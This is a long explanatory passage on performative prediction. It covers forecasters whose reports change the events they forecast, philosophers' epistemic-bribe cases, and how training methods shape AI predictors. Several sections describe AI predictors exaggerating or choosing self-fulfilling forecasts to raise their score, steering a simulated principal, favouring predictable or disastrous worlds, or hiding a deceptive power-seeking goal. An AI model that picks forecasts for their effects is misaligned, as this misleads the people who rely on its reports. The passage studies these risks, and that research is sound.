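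The expert might refuse to give a forecast on these terms. If she expects the mayor to hire the hall anyway, she may do better by staying silent and benefiting from the booking. To ensure she takes part whatever she expects him to do, the mayor may have to pay her as much as the largest difference his decision could make to her. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult experts who have little stake in the decision, who share the principal's interests, or who can be required to give a forecast.

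Suppose the mayor knows each of her possible benefits from the booking only to within a range of width δ and bases the deduction on the midpoint. Boutilier proves that she can then gain at most δ by misreporting. Since a misreport of size d lowers her expected score by d² under the Brier rule, she will not misreport by more than √δ. If δ is 0.01, her report may be off by up to 10 percentage points. To reduce this to 1 percentage point, the mayor would have to know her benefits a hundred times as precisely or pay her a hundred times as much per point of score. Higher payments help because they increase what she loses by misreporting without making the booking worth more to her.

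A misreport harms the mayor only if it changes his decision. This can happen only when her credence is close to his threshold, where he is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. If each extra percentage point in the probability of rain raises the value of the hall relative to the park by $100, a misreport of at most 10 points can cost him at most $1,000. Boutilier proves similar limits for any number of outcomes and decisions. He also points out that the penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near the thresholds, and steepest where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

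These results assume that the forecast doesn't affect whether the event happens. When it does, compensation can make an accurate report inaccurate. The forecaster with k = 0.2 correctly reported 0.6. If the newspaper gave her an extra 0.2 points whenever the event happened, the points would offset her dislike of the event and leave only her preference for a higher score, so she would report 0.675.

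### Tests that separate the two preferences

The principal has to know k to set the right compensation, but can't infer k from accurate reports. An experimenter can learn more by changing the forecaster's situation.

One test is to make the scores equal. In the bank-run example, the correct forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 tie under the Brier rule. If the forecaster may report only one of these, she has no score-based reason to prefer either, but her choice changes the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. Even a tiny preference about whether a run happens would then decide which she reports. She must be limited to these two reports because she would otherwise score best by reporting that a run was certain.

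A forecaster who consistently picks 0.1 may want the bank to survive. But an honest forecaster who corrects her private forecast until it stops changing would also reach 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6. Bank runs are rare, so she would nearly always start below 0.6 and report 0.1, even if she didn't care whether the bank survived.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for which forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be correct but have different expected scores. An oracle that maximises its expected score reports 80%, while one that truthfully reports its estimates needs a tiebreaker to choose between them. Under the Brier rule the expected losses are 0.16 and 0.21, so in the combined model a forecaster picks 30% only if k is above 0.1. A report of 30% is therefore evidence against a pure score preference,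 but it could reflect either a dislike of the event or a truthful forecaster's tiebreaker. A report of 80% is weak evidence of a pure score preference, because a truthful forecaster using a tiebreaker or a forecaster with a slight dislike of the event could also give it.

Suppose three forecasts would be correct, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster in the combined model choosing among them never picks the middle one, whatever the value of k. Oesterheld and colleagues' convexity argument still applies, because adding a multiple of the probability to a convex curve leaves it convex. A forecaster who regularly reports 0.6 must be choosing in some other way, for example by reporting the first correct forecast she finds.

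The experimenter can also change the scoring rule. Suppose the newspaper adds a bonus of b points if there is a run, and again allows only reports of 0.1 and 0.9. A forecaster who cares only about her score picks 0.9 for any positive bonus, or 0.1 if the bonus is for survival instead. One who dislikes runs switches to 0.9 only when b exceeds k. The bonus at which she switches therefore measures her outcome preference, much as de Finetti's ticket prices measured credence. But if she never switches, we can't tell whether she strongly wants the bank to survive or ignores her score and always breaks ties the same way.

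A third test is to relabel the outcomes. If the newspaper asks for the probability that the bank will survive, the correct forecasts are still 0.1 and 0.9, but their meanings are reversed. A forecaster who favours low numbers will now report 0.1 and bring about a run, whereas one who wants to save the bank will report 0.9. But a forecaster who starts from her private forecast may also report 0.9, because if she thinks runs are rare, she will start from a high probability of survival. To rule this out, the experimenter could keep the numbers and the private forecast the same but replace the run with a welcome event, such as a rush of new deposits. If the forecaster's choice changes, she is probably responding to what the event is.

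In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used relabelling on 16 language models. They described 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked each model separately for the probabilities of success and failure. If a model gave 70% for success and 40% for failure, they counted the extra 10 points as optimism. Fourteen models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points on average. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic by about 5 and 8 points. When the description included the relevant success rate, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

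The inconsistency may come from how the models estimate probabilities, so these biases aren't evidence that the models preferred any outcome. Their answers earned no score and could not affect the imaginary exams. Consistent answers wouldn't rule out such a preference. In the earlier example, the forecaster with k = 1 would report a probability of 0.3 that the event happens and 0.7 that it doesn't. Her answers add up to 1, but both are wrong by 21 percentage points because she wants to prevent the event.

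### Whether favouring predictable worlds is an outcome preference

One could argue that a preference for scores is already a preference about the world, although these tests treat it as distinct from a preference for outcomes. Honest forecasts score better on more predictable events, so a forecaster who wants a high score prefers a more predictable world. Rubi and Johannes consider this dangerous in a powerful oracle because life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

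One reply is that she wants predictability only as a means to a better score. Her ranking of worlds changes with the scoring rule. For example, she preferred opposite outcomes for the bank under the exponential rule and its mirror image. A predictable world also doesn't help her if her report is wrong. If she reports 0.1 for an event with a 90% chance, her expected loss is 0.73. If the newspaper guaranteed her a perfect score, she would no longer care how predictable the world was. Someone who valued predictability for its own sake would still care, and would even give up points to make unscored events more predictable.

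This reply seems right about what she ultimately wants, so her preference for scores isn't a preference for outcomes. But it doesn't follow that she brings about predictable events unintentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with some other action, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also counts means as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, although it wants them only for the coffee.

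We can apply this test to the forecaster who cares only about her score and reports 0.675, which raises the event's probability to 0.6225. If the probability would be 0.6225 whatever she reported, her expected loss would be lower from reporting 0.6 (0.2355) than from reporting 0.675 (0.2378). So she exaggerates to make the event more likely, and by this definition she intends that effect. She wants the event only for the sake of her score, but this makes little difference to the people affected.

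Whether she has such a motive depends on what her report can affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between variables an agent would benefit from controlling and variables it has an incentive to control through its decision. The paper proves that the structure of a situation allows the second kind of incentive only if the decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect the agent's reward. A forecaster would score better if she could control whether there was a frost, but her report doesn't affect the weather, so she has no reason to use it to try. If her report affects whether a bank run happens, the same preference for a higher score can give her a reason to cause one.

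Ward and colleagues also describe how to infer intentions from behaviour, by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. With forecasts, the experimenter would have to fix the event's probability at the value the forecaster's report had produced, because any other value would give even an honest forecaster a reason to change her report. The method would detect the forecaster who reports 0.675, since she would switch to 0.6225, but would miss the one with k = 0.2, who would report 0.6 either way.

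## Thought experiments about beliefs that change the facts

In the cases so far, people react to a forecaster's report, and her credence matters only because it guides that report. But a belief can sometimes affect whether it is true even if no one reports it. A gymnast who doubts that she can hold a handstand may wobble because of the doubt. If credences can change the facts they are about, even holding a credence begins to look like something a person could do for its results.

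### Rating credences by their accuracy

Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a credence as if it were an act, and rates each possible credence by its expected accuracy. Philosophers usually measure accuracy with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, though nobody pays the believer. They need not assume that people can choose their beliefs. Carr suggests in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that we can read the theory as a way of evaluating other people's credences rather than as advice on what to do.

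The theory is appealing partly because it could explain the rules of rational belief. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) describes a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and also 0.4 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, one credence is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so his average Brier loss is 0.26. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would lower the average loss to 0.25 in either case. Bojan therefore has a reason to obey the laws of probability that doesn't depend on the risk of losing money to a bookmaker.

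Early versions of the theory assumed, much as McCarthy did, that the facts do not depend on which credences a person adopts. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017) discusses three cases from 2013 in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption.

### Promotion, Leap and Imps

In the thought experiment Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice can't fake low confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

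In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x.

In Imps, Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. So each has an even chance of coming out if she is certain the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain there is no child.

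We can describe these cases with reaction functions and fixed points, putting the credence in place of the report.

| Case | Chance of the event | Fixed points | Lowest expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | x | Every credence | 0 or 1 |
| Imps | 1 for the visible child, 1 − x/2 for each of the others | 1 for the visible child, 0.5 for each of the others | 0 for the visible child, 1 for each of the others |

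In Imps, suppose Emily's credence in each summerhouse child equals its true chance of coming out. Her expected Brier loss, added up over all eleven children, is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she believes the evidence, x is 1 and her expected loss is 2.5. She loses nothing on the visible child and 0.25 on each child in the summerhouse, whose behaviour is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If she denies the evidence, x is 0 and her loss is 1, all of it on the visible child. Denial avoids the loss of 0.25 on each summerhouse child, so it gives a lower expected loss whenever there are more than four of them. Konek and Levinstein point out that a different accuracy measure wouldn't solve the problem, because for any measure there is a similar case in which denying the evidence scores best.

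Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe". Accepting it looks irrational because Emily has conclusive evidence the child is there. The gain in accuracy about the other ten gives her no reason to think the grass is empty.

### Evidential and causal versions

Decision theorists have two standard methods of accounting for an option's effects. The evidential method rates a credence by how accurate it is likely to be, given that someone has adopted it. The causal method rates it by how accurate it would be if they adopted it. The methods agree in these three cases because the credence both influences the event and is evidence about it.

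The evidential and causal versions disagree when a credence is correlated with a fact but doesn't affect it. Suppose a gene makes people both confident of a long life and likely to have one, so that people with credence x in reaching 90 do so with frequency x. The evidential version favours a credence of 0 or 1, because people with those credences turn out to be right. The causal version doesn't count this in favour of certainty, because becoming certain wouldn't change how long anyone lives.

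Under both versions, Alice should have a credence of 0.5, which seems correct because it is the only credence that matches her chance of promotion. But this match depends on the symmetry of the example. If her chance were 0.6 − 0.5x instead, the only matching credence would be 0.4, but her expected Brier loss would be lowest at 0.425, where her chance of promotion is 0.3875. Under both versions, Alice should then be slightly overconfident, for the same reason that a score-maximising forecaster misreports.

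Under both versions, Bob should be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fail. Greaves felt pulled in two directions, because only an extreme credence is sure to match the outcome perfectly, but any credence Bob adopts will match his chance of success. Both versions also imply that Emily should take the bribe, so switching between them doesn't help with the hardest case.

### Direction of fit

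Konek and Levinstein accept the calculation about Emily but deny that it measures the rationality of her beliefs. They start from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record.

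The man's list expresses his desires, and his actions are good to the extent that they make the world fit those desires, whereas the detective's record expresses her beliefs, which are good to the extent that they fit the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Konek and Levinstein add that if God believed there was light when there was none, the belief would be inaccurate even if it then caused light to appear.

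They conclude that we should rate acts and states differently. To rate the act of adopting a credence, we let the facts change with it, as in the calculation above. To rate the state of having a credence, we hold the facts fixed, including any effects of the credence the person already has, and ask which credence would fit them best. A learning algorithm that treats its data as fixed makes the second kind of comparison.

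On their view, a person is irrational if she prefers some other credal state to her own, or ought to, given her evidence. Suppose that having credence x in an event makes its chance f(x). With the facts held fixed, the credence with the lowest expected Brier loss is f(x), so she has reason to prefer another credence unless her own is a fixed point, that is, f(x) = x. Alice must therefore have a credence of 0.5, or 0.4 with the altered boss, while Bob may have any credence.

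Emily fails the test if she takes the bribe. All eleven children are then outside, so the most accurate state would assign probability 1 to each being there, and she should prefer that state to her own. She can't reach it, because if she came to believe that the visible child was there, each of the others would have only an even chance of coming out. But Konek and Levinstein treat this as a fact about the act of changing her mind that doesn't affect how well her present beliefs fit the world.

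There is another argument that rationality concerns belief states. Building a particle accelerator or reading a sister's diary could make our beliefs more accurate, but failing to do either doesn't make anyone's beliefs irrational. If we judge the adoption of a credence by the accuracy it produces, we are making the same kind of practical judgment as when we judge whether to do those things, even if the person wants only accuracy.

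The test can leave someone with no rational credence. Suppose Alice is certain to be promoted if her credence that she will be is below 0.5, and certain not to be otherwise. There is no fixed point, as with the government that imposes distancing when a forecast exceeds 0.5. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is then irrational whatever she believes, and attribute this to the situation rather than to their theory. This seems an acceptable drawback, since any theory that approved of one of her credences would approve of a belief she could see was wrong.

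### Whether the bribe really improves accuracy

Joyce and Weatherson argue that Emily shouldn't take the bribe even if she cares only about accuracy, because the calculation leaves out most of her beliefs. If she is certain that the visible child isn't there and that the other ten will come out, she must also be certain about many combinations of these claims. For example, she must give no credence to the claim that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are both outside or both not outside, even though taking the bribe makes this claim true.

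Joyce and Weatherson score Emily on every proposition whose truth depends only on which children are outside, for which there are 2,048 possible combinations. If she takes the bribe, she is completely right about half of these propositions and completely wrong about the rest, so her average Brier loss is 0.5, compared with about 0.25 if she believes the evidence. They prove that taking the bribe also scores worse than believing the evidence under a wide class of other accuracy measures.

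But their proof covers only bribes that require Emily to be certain of a completely specific falsehood. Suppose she instead lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, which gives each of the others a 0.8 chance of coming out. Scored over the same full set of propositions, her expected average loss is 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 if she believes what she sees. The gain is tiny, but someone who chose credences purely for their expected accuracy would still doubt the presence of a child they could plainly see.

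Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that other bribes may succeed. In their example, Ankita can secure a true belief about one proposition by raising her credence in another from 0.90, its known chance, to 0.91. They leave a reply to a longer paper and mention only some possible doubts about the case for accepting this bribe. One doubt is that the case may blur the difference between credences that cause accuracy and credences that constitute it. This difference is close to the one Konek and Levinstein draw, so Joyce and Weatherson's proof about Emily doesn't remove the need for something like it.

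### Whether holding the facts fixed still aims at truth

Carr examines a case like Leap, in which a yoga student's credence that she will manage a handstand becomes her chance of managing it. Suppose her credence is 0.5. With the facts held fixed, that credence has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, and a credence of 1 has an expected loss of 0.5. But she knows that if she became certain of success, she would succeed and her loss would be zero.

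Carr concludes that 0.5 can't be the expected inaccuracy of anyone's actual belief in success. That figure comes from comparing a credence, treated as a mathematical object, with facts in situations where nobody holds that credence. If the student wants to end up with accurate beliefs, she has no obvious reason to care about this comparison.

Carr nevertheless thinks that the student may rationally remain uncertain. Her teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure. She might also have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that she tends to stay uncertain in such circumstances. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. So Carr prefers rules that hold the facts fixed and gives up the claim that rational belief aims at accuracy.

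Konek and Levinstein answer this kind of objection with a comparison to buying a birthday present. You could buy your partner socks and slip her a pill that makes her want them, but it would be better to find out what she already wants and buy that. They say credences should likewise achieve accuracy by conforming to the world, not by changing it. The comparison makes their rule intuitive, but in using it they also concede part of Carr's point, because accuracy alone doesn't explain why one way of achieving it is better than another.

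If rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy, as Carr holds, then accuracy can't explain why Bojan should obey the laws of probability, and Carr admits that the rules need some other justification. These rules also permit strange combinations of beliefs, such as being certain that it will rain and certain that one doesn't believe it will. Konek and Levinstein rule out such combinations by assuming that people always know their own credences.

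### Incoherence and trade-offs

The philosopher Michael Caie drew the opposite lesson in 2013. According to Carr, he argued that if rationality requires accuracy, it can require breaking the laws of probability. In Carr's version of his case, the student will manage the handstand only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. If she has a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, she succeeds, and her total Brier loss is 0.25. If her credences must add up to 1, the lowest total loss she can achieve is 0.5, with a credence of 0.5 in each outcome.

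However, she can't hold the credences Caie recommends while fully aware of what they are. If she is certain that she won't fail, and knows that a credence of 0.5 guarantees success, she has good reason to raise that credence to 1. She is therefore irrational by Konek and Levinstein's test. But every alternative in this case also fails the test, so it doesn't show that credences obeying the laws of probability are any better for her.

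In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) rejects every theory that derives what we should believe from the value of true belief. Such theories permit trade-offs between beliefs, just as some moral theories permit harming one person to benefit several others. Berker thinks that nearly everyone would find these trade-offs between beliefs unacceptable. On this view, whether Emily should believe that the visible child is there does not depend on how the belief affects her accuracy about the other children.

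Joyce and Weatherson object that this would forbid too much. When Bojan moves his two credences from 0.4 to 0.5, one gets closer to the truth and the other gets further away. If he may never make one belief less accurate to improve their overall accuracy, he can refuse to change them, and most arguments for the laws of probability fail. Berker's principle is plausible for Emily, but it needs some limit that allows Bojan to correct himself. A ban on trade-offs between propositions also can't settle Leap, which involves only one proposition. Carr recounts a different example of Berker's for that kind of case. A patient has an illness from which 80% of people don't recover, but believing that she will recover would cure her. Intuitively, she isn't required to believe it just because the belief would come true.

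A 2022 blog post, *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, disputes the assumption, shared by Greaves, Carr, and Konek and Levinstein, that Imps is puzzling because Emily's belief affects the other children. The post compares her with a man who can use a device to replace his mistaken beliefs about fish with an expert's. Using the device seems acceptable even if he loses a few true beliefs. Emily's bribe is worse, the post argues, because it would leave her seeing a child while certain that there is none. That would be irrational even if the other children were coming out anyway, so holding the facts fixed doesn't address the underlying problem.

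This exposes a gap in Konek and Levinstein's reply. Emily fails their test because the visible child still counts as part of her evidence after she has stopped believing the child is there, and accuracy doesn't explain why it should. But a mismatch with experience can't fully explain these cases, because Bob sees nothing that contradicts any credence about his jump. His case is puzzling only because his confidence affects the jump.

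### From beliefs to announcements

Even if Konek and Levinstein are right about credences, their argument doesn't extend to reports, because reporting is an act and they judge acts by their effects.

Suppose the summerhouse children can't read Emily's mind but do read the forecasts she pins to the garden gate, and a newspaper scores all eleven forecasts. If she posts 0 for the visible child and 1 for each of the others, her Brier loss is 1, compared with an expected loss of 2.5 for the honest forecasts. This time she can do so without deceiving herself, because she can still believe that the visible child is there and, knowing how the other ten will react, be certain that they will come out. Her credences are then perfectly accurate and pass Konek and Levinstein's test. Only the forecast she posts for the visible child is false, and if she cares only about her score, their theory of action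 recommends posting it.

A requirement to be honest would rule this out, but that is a rule about what to say, and she might follow it because she dislikes lying or because readers depend on her. Direction of fit explains why her belief that the visible child is there should follow the evidence, but it does not explain why her notice should match her belief.

An honest forecaster may also have more than one forecast to choose from, as the bank analyst does with her three correct forecasts. She is like Bob in Leap, where any credence passes Konek and Levinstein's test once he has it. But the analyst can decide which number to print, while Bob may have no control over how confident he feels at the edge of the chasm.

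## Arguments about AI systems trained only to predict

An AI system trained only to predict could resemble either the bank analyst or Bob. It might choose its forecasts for their effects, or it might just output what training has led it to expect. AI safety researchers disagree about which is more likely, and much of the disagreement is about how training works.

### The case for indifference

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher porby, defends the view that systems trained only to predict are indifferent to outcomes. The post calls a system goal-agnostic if the system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. The main candidates are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of a text. Such a model can play good chess by predicting a strong player's moves, but its outputs are directed at winning only when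 the context implies a strong player.

One argument relies on the breadth of the training data. Suppose a model learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affected its predictions of ordinary games, those predictions would get worse and training would correct them. If the training data is varied enough, hardly any preference could affect all of the model's predictions without making some of them worse.

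Another argument is that being a good predictor differs from wanting to predict well. A model that wanted to predict well might accept a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be either of two words, and one of them would begin a very predictable passage. If the model gave that word a probability of 90% instead of 50%, its expected logarithmic loss for this prediction would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. The model would gain nothing in return, because the rest of the training text is already written. porby points out that this would change if the model were trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode.

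The post concedes that predictions about things the model itself will influence could be an exception, because the model's answer can vary if nothing in the training or the prompt settles how to make them. The post argues that even short prompts contain enough information to prevent this. But more information doesn't always narrow the answer to one. Even with complete information about the depositors, the bank analyst could have given any of three correct forecasts.

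### The worry about self-fulfilling predictions

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated the danger with a donor who plans to give a charity £1 million. The donor first asks the charity to predict his gift, then gives £1 less than it predicts. The only correct prediction is £0. If he instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. A donor who departs from the prediction by only £1 can therefore move the correct prediction £1 million away from what he would have given if he hadn't asked for one.

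Armstrong thought real donors rarely behave like this. He was more concerned about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI system predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may close it, and if the system predicts an enormous profit, she may stake everything on the one risky project that could produce it.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to predict accurately. Its makers argue about whether it will learn to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) considers how such a machine would model itself. A sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, suggests that the machine could produce such prophecies even if it modeled itself only vaguely, as a device whose predictions always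 seem to come true. It might then predict an event merely because it expects that device to predict the event.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the worry to large language models. They imagine a model trained on past share prices and news, whose owners trade on its forecasts. If it forecasts a fall, the owners may sell and cause one. Investors as a group would prefer the price to rise, but each does better by selling once they expect a fall. People might refuse to act on a forecast that looked disastrous, but this would favour forecasts that merely look good to their readers.

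Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and never sacrifices one to make later ones easier. This is the behaviour porby expects from training on text. But even a myopic model could have a reason to influence events, because the most accurate single prediction may be one that makes its own outcome nearly certain.

### Whether training takes the effect into account

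Training on old data gives a model no reason to count its predictions' influence on events, because its predictions never influenced those data. It also doesn't teach the model to ignore that influence, since the data contain no cases where its prediction should have changed the outcome and didn't. Hubinger and colleagues do not claim that such training teaches a model to manipulate events.

Training is consequence-invariant if none of its signals depend on the effects of releasing the model's predictions. Training on a fixed archive meets this condition. If developers continue training after release, those effects appear in the new data, and what the model learns from them depends on the training method.

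In an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) define two kinds of prediction that training might lead to. For a single probability, the definitions are as follows.

- A prediction p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)). This is the score-maximising report.
- A prediction p* is performatively stable if no other report p has a higher value of S(p, f(p*)). Here the event's probability stays at the value that p* produced.

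Under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable predictions are exactly the fixed points of the reaction function. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With suitable numbers, its reaction function is f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, so the optimal forecast is 0.675 and the stable forecast is 0.6.

Suppose a developer releases a predictor that reports a probability of 0.5 for an event. The developer then records how often the event happens, refits the predictor to those records and repeats the process.

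| Round | Report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.591 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.5973 |
| 4 | 0.5973 | 0.5992 |

Each round of refitting moves the report 70% of the way to the stable prediction of 0.6, even though the developer is fitting the predictor for accuracy alone. If the developer starts at the optimal report of 0.675, refitting moves the predictor away from it, first to 0.6225 and then to 0.607.

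This happens because refitting compares every candidate report on the same records. On records collected while the predictor was reporting 0.6, a report of 0.675 has an average Brier loss of 0.2456, compared with 0.24 for 0.6. The records don't show that the higher report would have made the event more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable prediction if the loss is well behaved and outcomes aren't too sensitive to the model. For the Brier loss and a single probability, refitting converges if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. In their example without a stable prediction, which has the same structure as the pandemic case, refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

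### Stop-gradients

Neural networks usually learn through many small adjustments instead of complete refits. Each adjustment follows the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the network's output changes. When the report affects the event, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)[f(p) − p] + f′(p)G′(p).

The first term is the benefit of moving the report closer to the event's current probability, and the second is the benefit of changing that probability. A stop-gradient instruction applied to f(p) makes the software treat f(p) as a constant when it calculates the gradient, which removes the second term. The remaining term is zero at every fixed point.

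In the running example under the Brier rule, the first term is zero at a report of 0.6 and the second is 0.06, so the full gradient would push the report higher. At 0.675 the terms cancel, at −0.105 and +0.105. The stop-gradient removes the second term, and the remaining −0.105 pushes the report back towards 0.6.

Treutlein and Hudson show that ordinary training on live outcomes has the same effect without an added stop-gradient. After the predictor reports a probability and the event happens or doesn't, the software calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on the same outcome. At a report of 0.6, the Brier rule gives an upward push of 0.8 if the event happens and a downward push of 1.2 if it doesn't. Since the event happens 60% of the time, the pushes cancel on average.

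Treutlein and Hudson prove that a predictor following these average pushes in small enough steps converges to a fixed point from any nearby report, provided that f has a slope below 1 at that point. This includes steeply negative slopes, which were a problem for complete refitting. Simon's pollster overshot by more and more when voters strongly favoured the underdog. If she moved only a fifth of the way each time, her forecasts would go from 52% to 51.4%, 51.1% and 50.95%, approaching the correct 50.8%.

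This kind of learning holds the facts fixed, as Konek and Levinstein recommend for beliefs. Carr objected that this doesn't really aim at accuracy. But holding the facts fixed seems to be an advantage for a predictor whose users want to know how likely an event is.

Other training methods do take into account the report's effect on the outcome. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, try different reports and reinforce the ones that score well. They evaluate each report under the probability it produces, so they favour 0.675 over 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training methods can have the same result if developers keep whichever method gives the lowest total loss on live outcomes. Hudson's small networks learned to steer a simulated principal when their training rewarded them for influencing her choice, which fits this analysis.

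Selection by score is most likely to produce manipulation where readers react most strongly to the forecast. In the running example, the two reports have average losses of 0.2400 and 0.2378, and a developer would need about 30,000 scored forecasts of each kind to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. With the reaction function f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, a report of 1 scores far better than the correct 0.5, and a few dozen forecasts of each kind would be enough.

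Some researchers want training to account for a model's effects on outcomes. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that stable models can have much higher losses than optimal ones, and develop algorithms that minimise a model's loss with its effects included. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the stable point as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable prediction because it is honest. The disagreement is partly about the model's purpose, since a lender may reasonably want a model that lowers its losses by reducing defaults.

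"Trained only for accuracy" can therefore describe two different systems. The same scoring rule leads to a report of 0.6 if training holds the event's probability fixed, and 0.675 if training compares the results of different reports.

### Regret and prediction markets

Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for other ways of judging forecasts, including regret, which is how much worse a forecaster scores than the best available rival. The rival knows the event's probability each time but treats it as fixed. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster's average regret is the average of [p − f(p)]². In the running example, a forecaster who always reports 0.675 has a regret of 0.0028 per forecast, however many forecasts she makes. One who always reports 0.6 has no regret, although her score is slightly worse. Under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the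 average error does.

This result depends on how the rival is defined. If the rival is scored on the outcomes that its own reports would have caused, a forecaster who reports 0.6 has a regret of about 0.002 per forecast, and only the performatively optimal report has zero regret.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a market whose forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. Each trader receives a proper score, but a trader with little weight can barely affect the event, so its best report is close to the event's true probability. In the running example, a single trader would report 0.675. Ten equally weighted traders would each report about 0.604, and the true probability would be about 0.601. Treutlein and Hudson add that if one trader has a large weight, the market's forecast may be less accurate than the forecasts of traders with little weight.

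### When several predictions are stable

These results don't determine which fixed point a predictor will reach. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, refitting ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on whether the predictor starts above or below 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is also performatively stable, but refitting magnifies any small departure from it.

A few early events can also determine, by chance, whether the predictor ends up reassuring depositors or alarming them. Suppose each outcome moves the report a tenth of the way towards 1 if there is a run, or towards 0 if there isn't. Two runs in a row then raise a report of 0.55 to 0.64, while two periods without a run lower it to 0.45.

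Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a predictor that optimises its choice of fixed point, because the result depends on starting values and details of training, not on a goal. There is a good case that the result doesn't reflect a preference. If we replaced the bank run with a welcome rush of deposits and kept the numbers and the starting report the same, training would lead to the same forecast. Even a huge bonus for the bank's survival would make no difference, because once the outcome is fixed, the bonus is the same for every report.

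A system trained only to predict can still behave very much as if it had a preference. If something briefly moves its report from 0.9 to 0.8, training brings it back. It can even seem to prefer predictable people. Suppose a man asks a machine every morning whether he will walk to work, and then walks with exactly the probability it reports. Every report is correct, so the average change from training is always zero. But if each outcome still moves the report a tenth of the way towards 1 when he walks, or towards 0 when he doesn't, the report wanders up and down until it gets very close to 0 or 1. It then stays there because the outcome almost always matches it, and the man ends up walking either every day or never.

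The machine gained nothing from making him predictable, though an observer might conclude that it wanted to. Random changes to its reports were largest when his behaviour was most uncertain, and they stopped when his behaviour became certain. If these changes had shrunk quickly enough, the report could have settled anywhere. A tendency towards predictable outcomes therefore isn't sufficient evidence of a preference for them. We would also need to know whether a different reward or consequence would have changed the report.

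The developers may have preferences even if the predictor doesn't. Someone who understands the bank's depositors can choose a starting report that will save the bank or one that will ruin it. Developers can also accidentally reintroduce a preference for better scores if they train several predictors from different starting values and keep the one with the best record. In the bank-run example, reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09. If the higher fixed point were 0.95 instead, its expected loss would be 0.0475, and the developers would tend to keep the predictor that caused runs.

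### Goals that training does not reward

A network might also learn a goal that its training never rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues say that a well-trained language model might be a model of the world that simply predicts, an agent trying to minimise its loss or a deceptive agent seeking power, among other possibilities. They think this problem is easier to avoid in predictive models than in other systems because prediction is a simple objective, but they do not assume that it will be avoided. Treutlein and Hudson likewise warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training gave it the right incentives.

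In reply, porby argues that training would remove a hidden goal before the model could hide it. An early version of the goal would make some predictions worse, and training would correct them. A model that already predicted well would be unlikely to acquire such a goal all at once, because training proceeds by small improvements.

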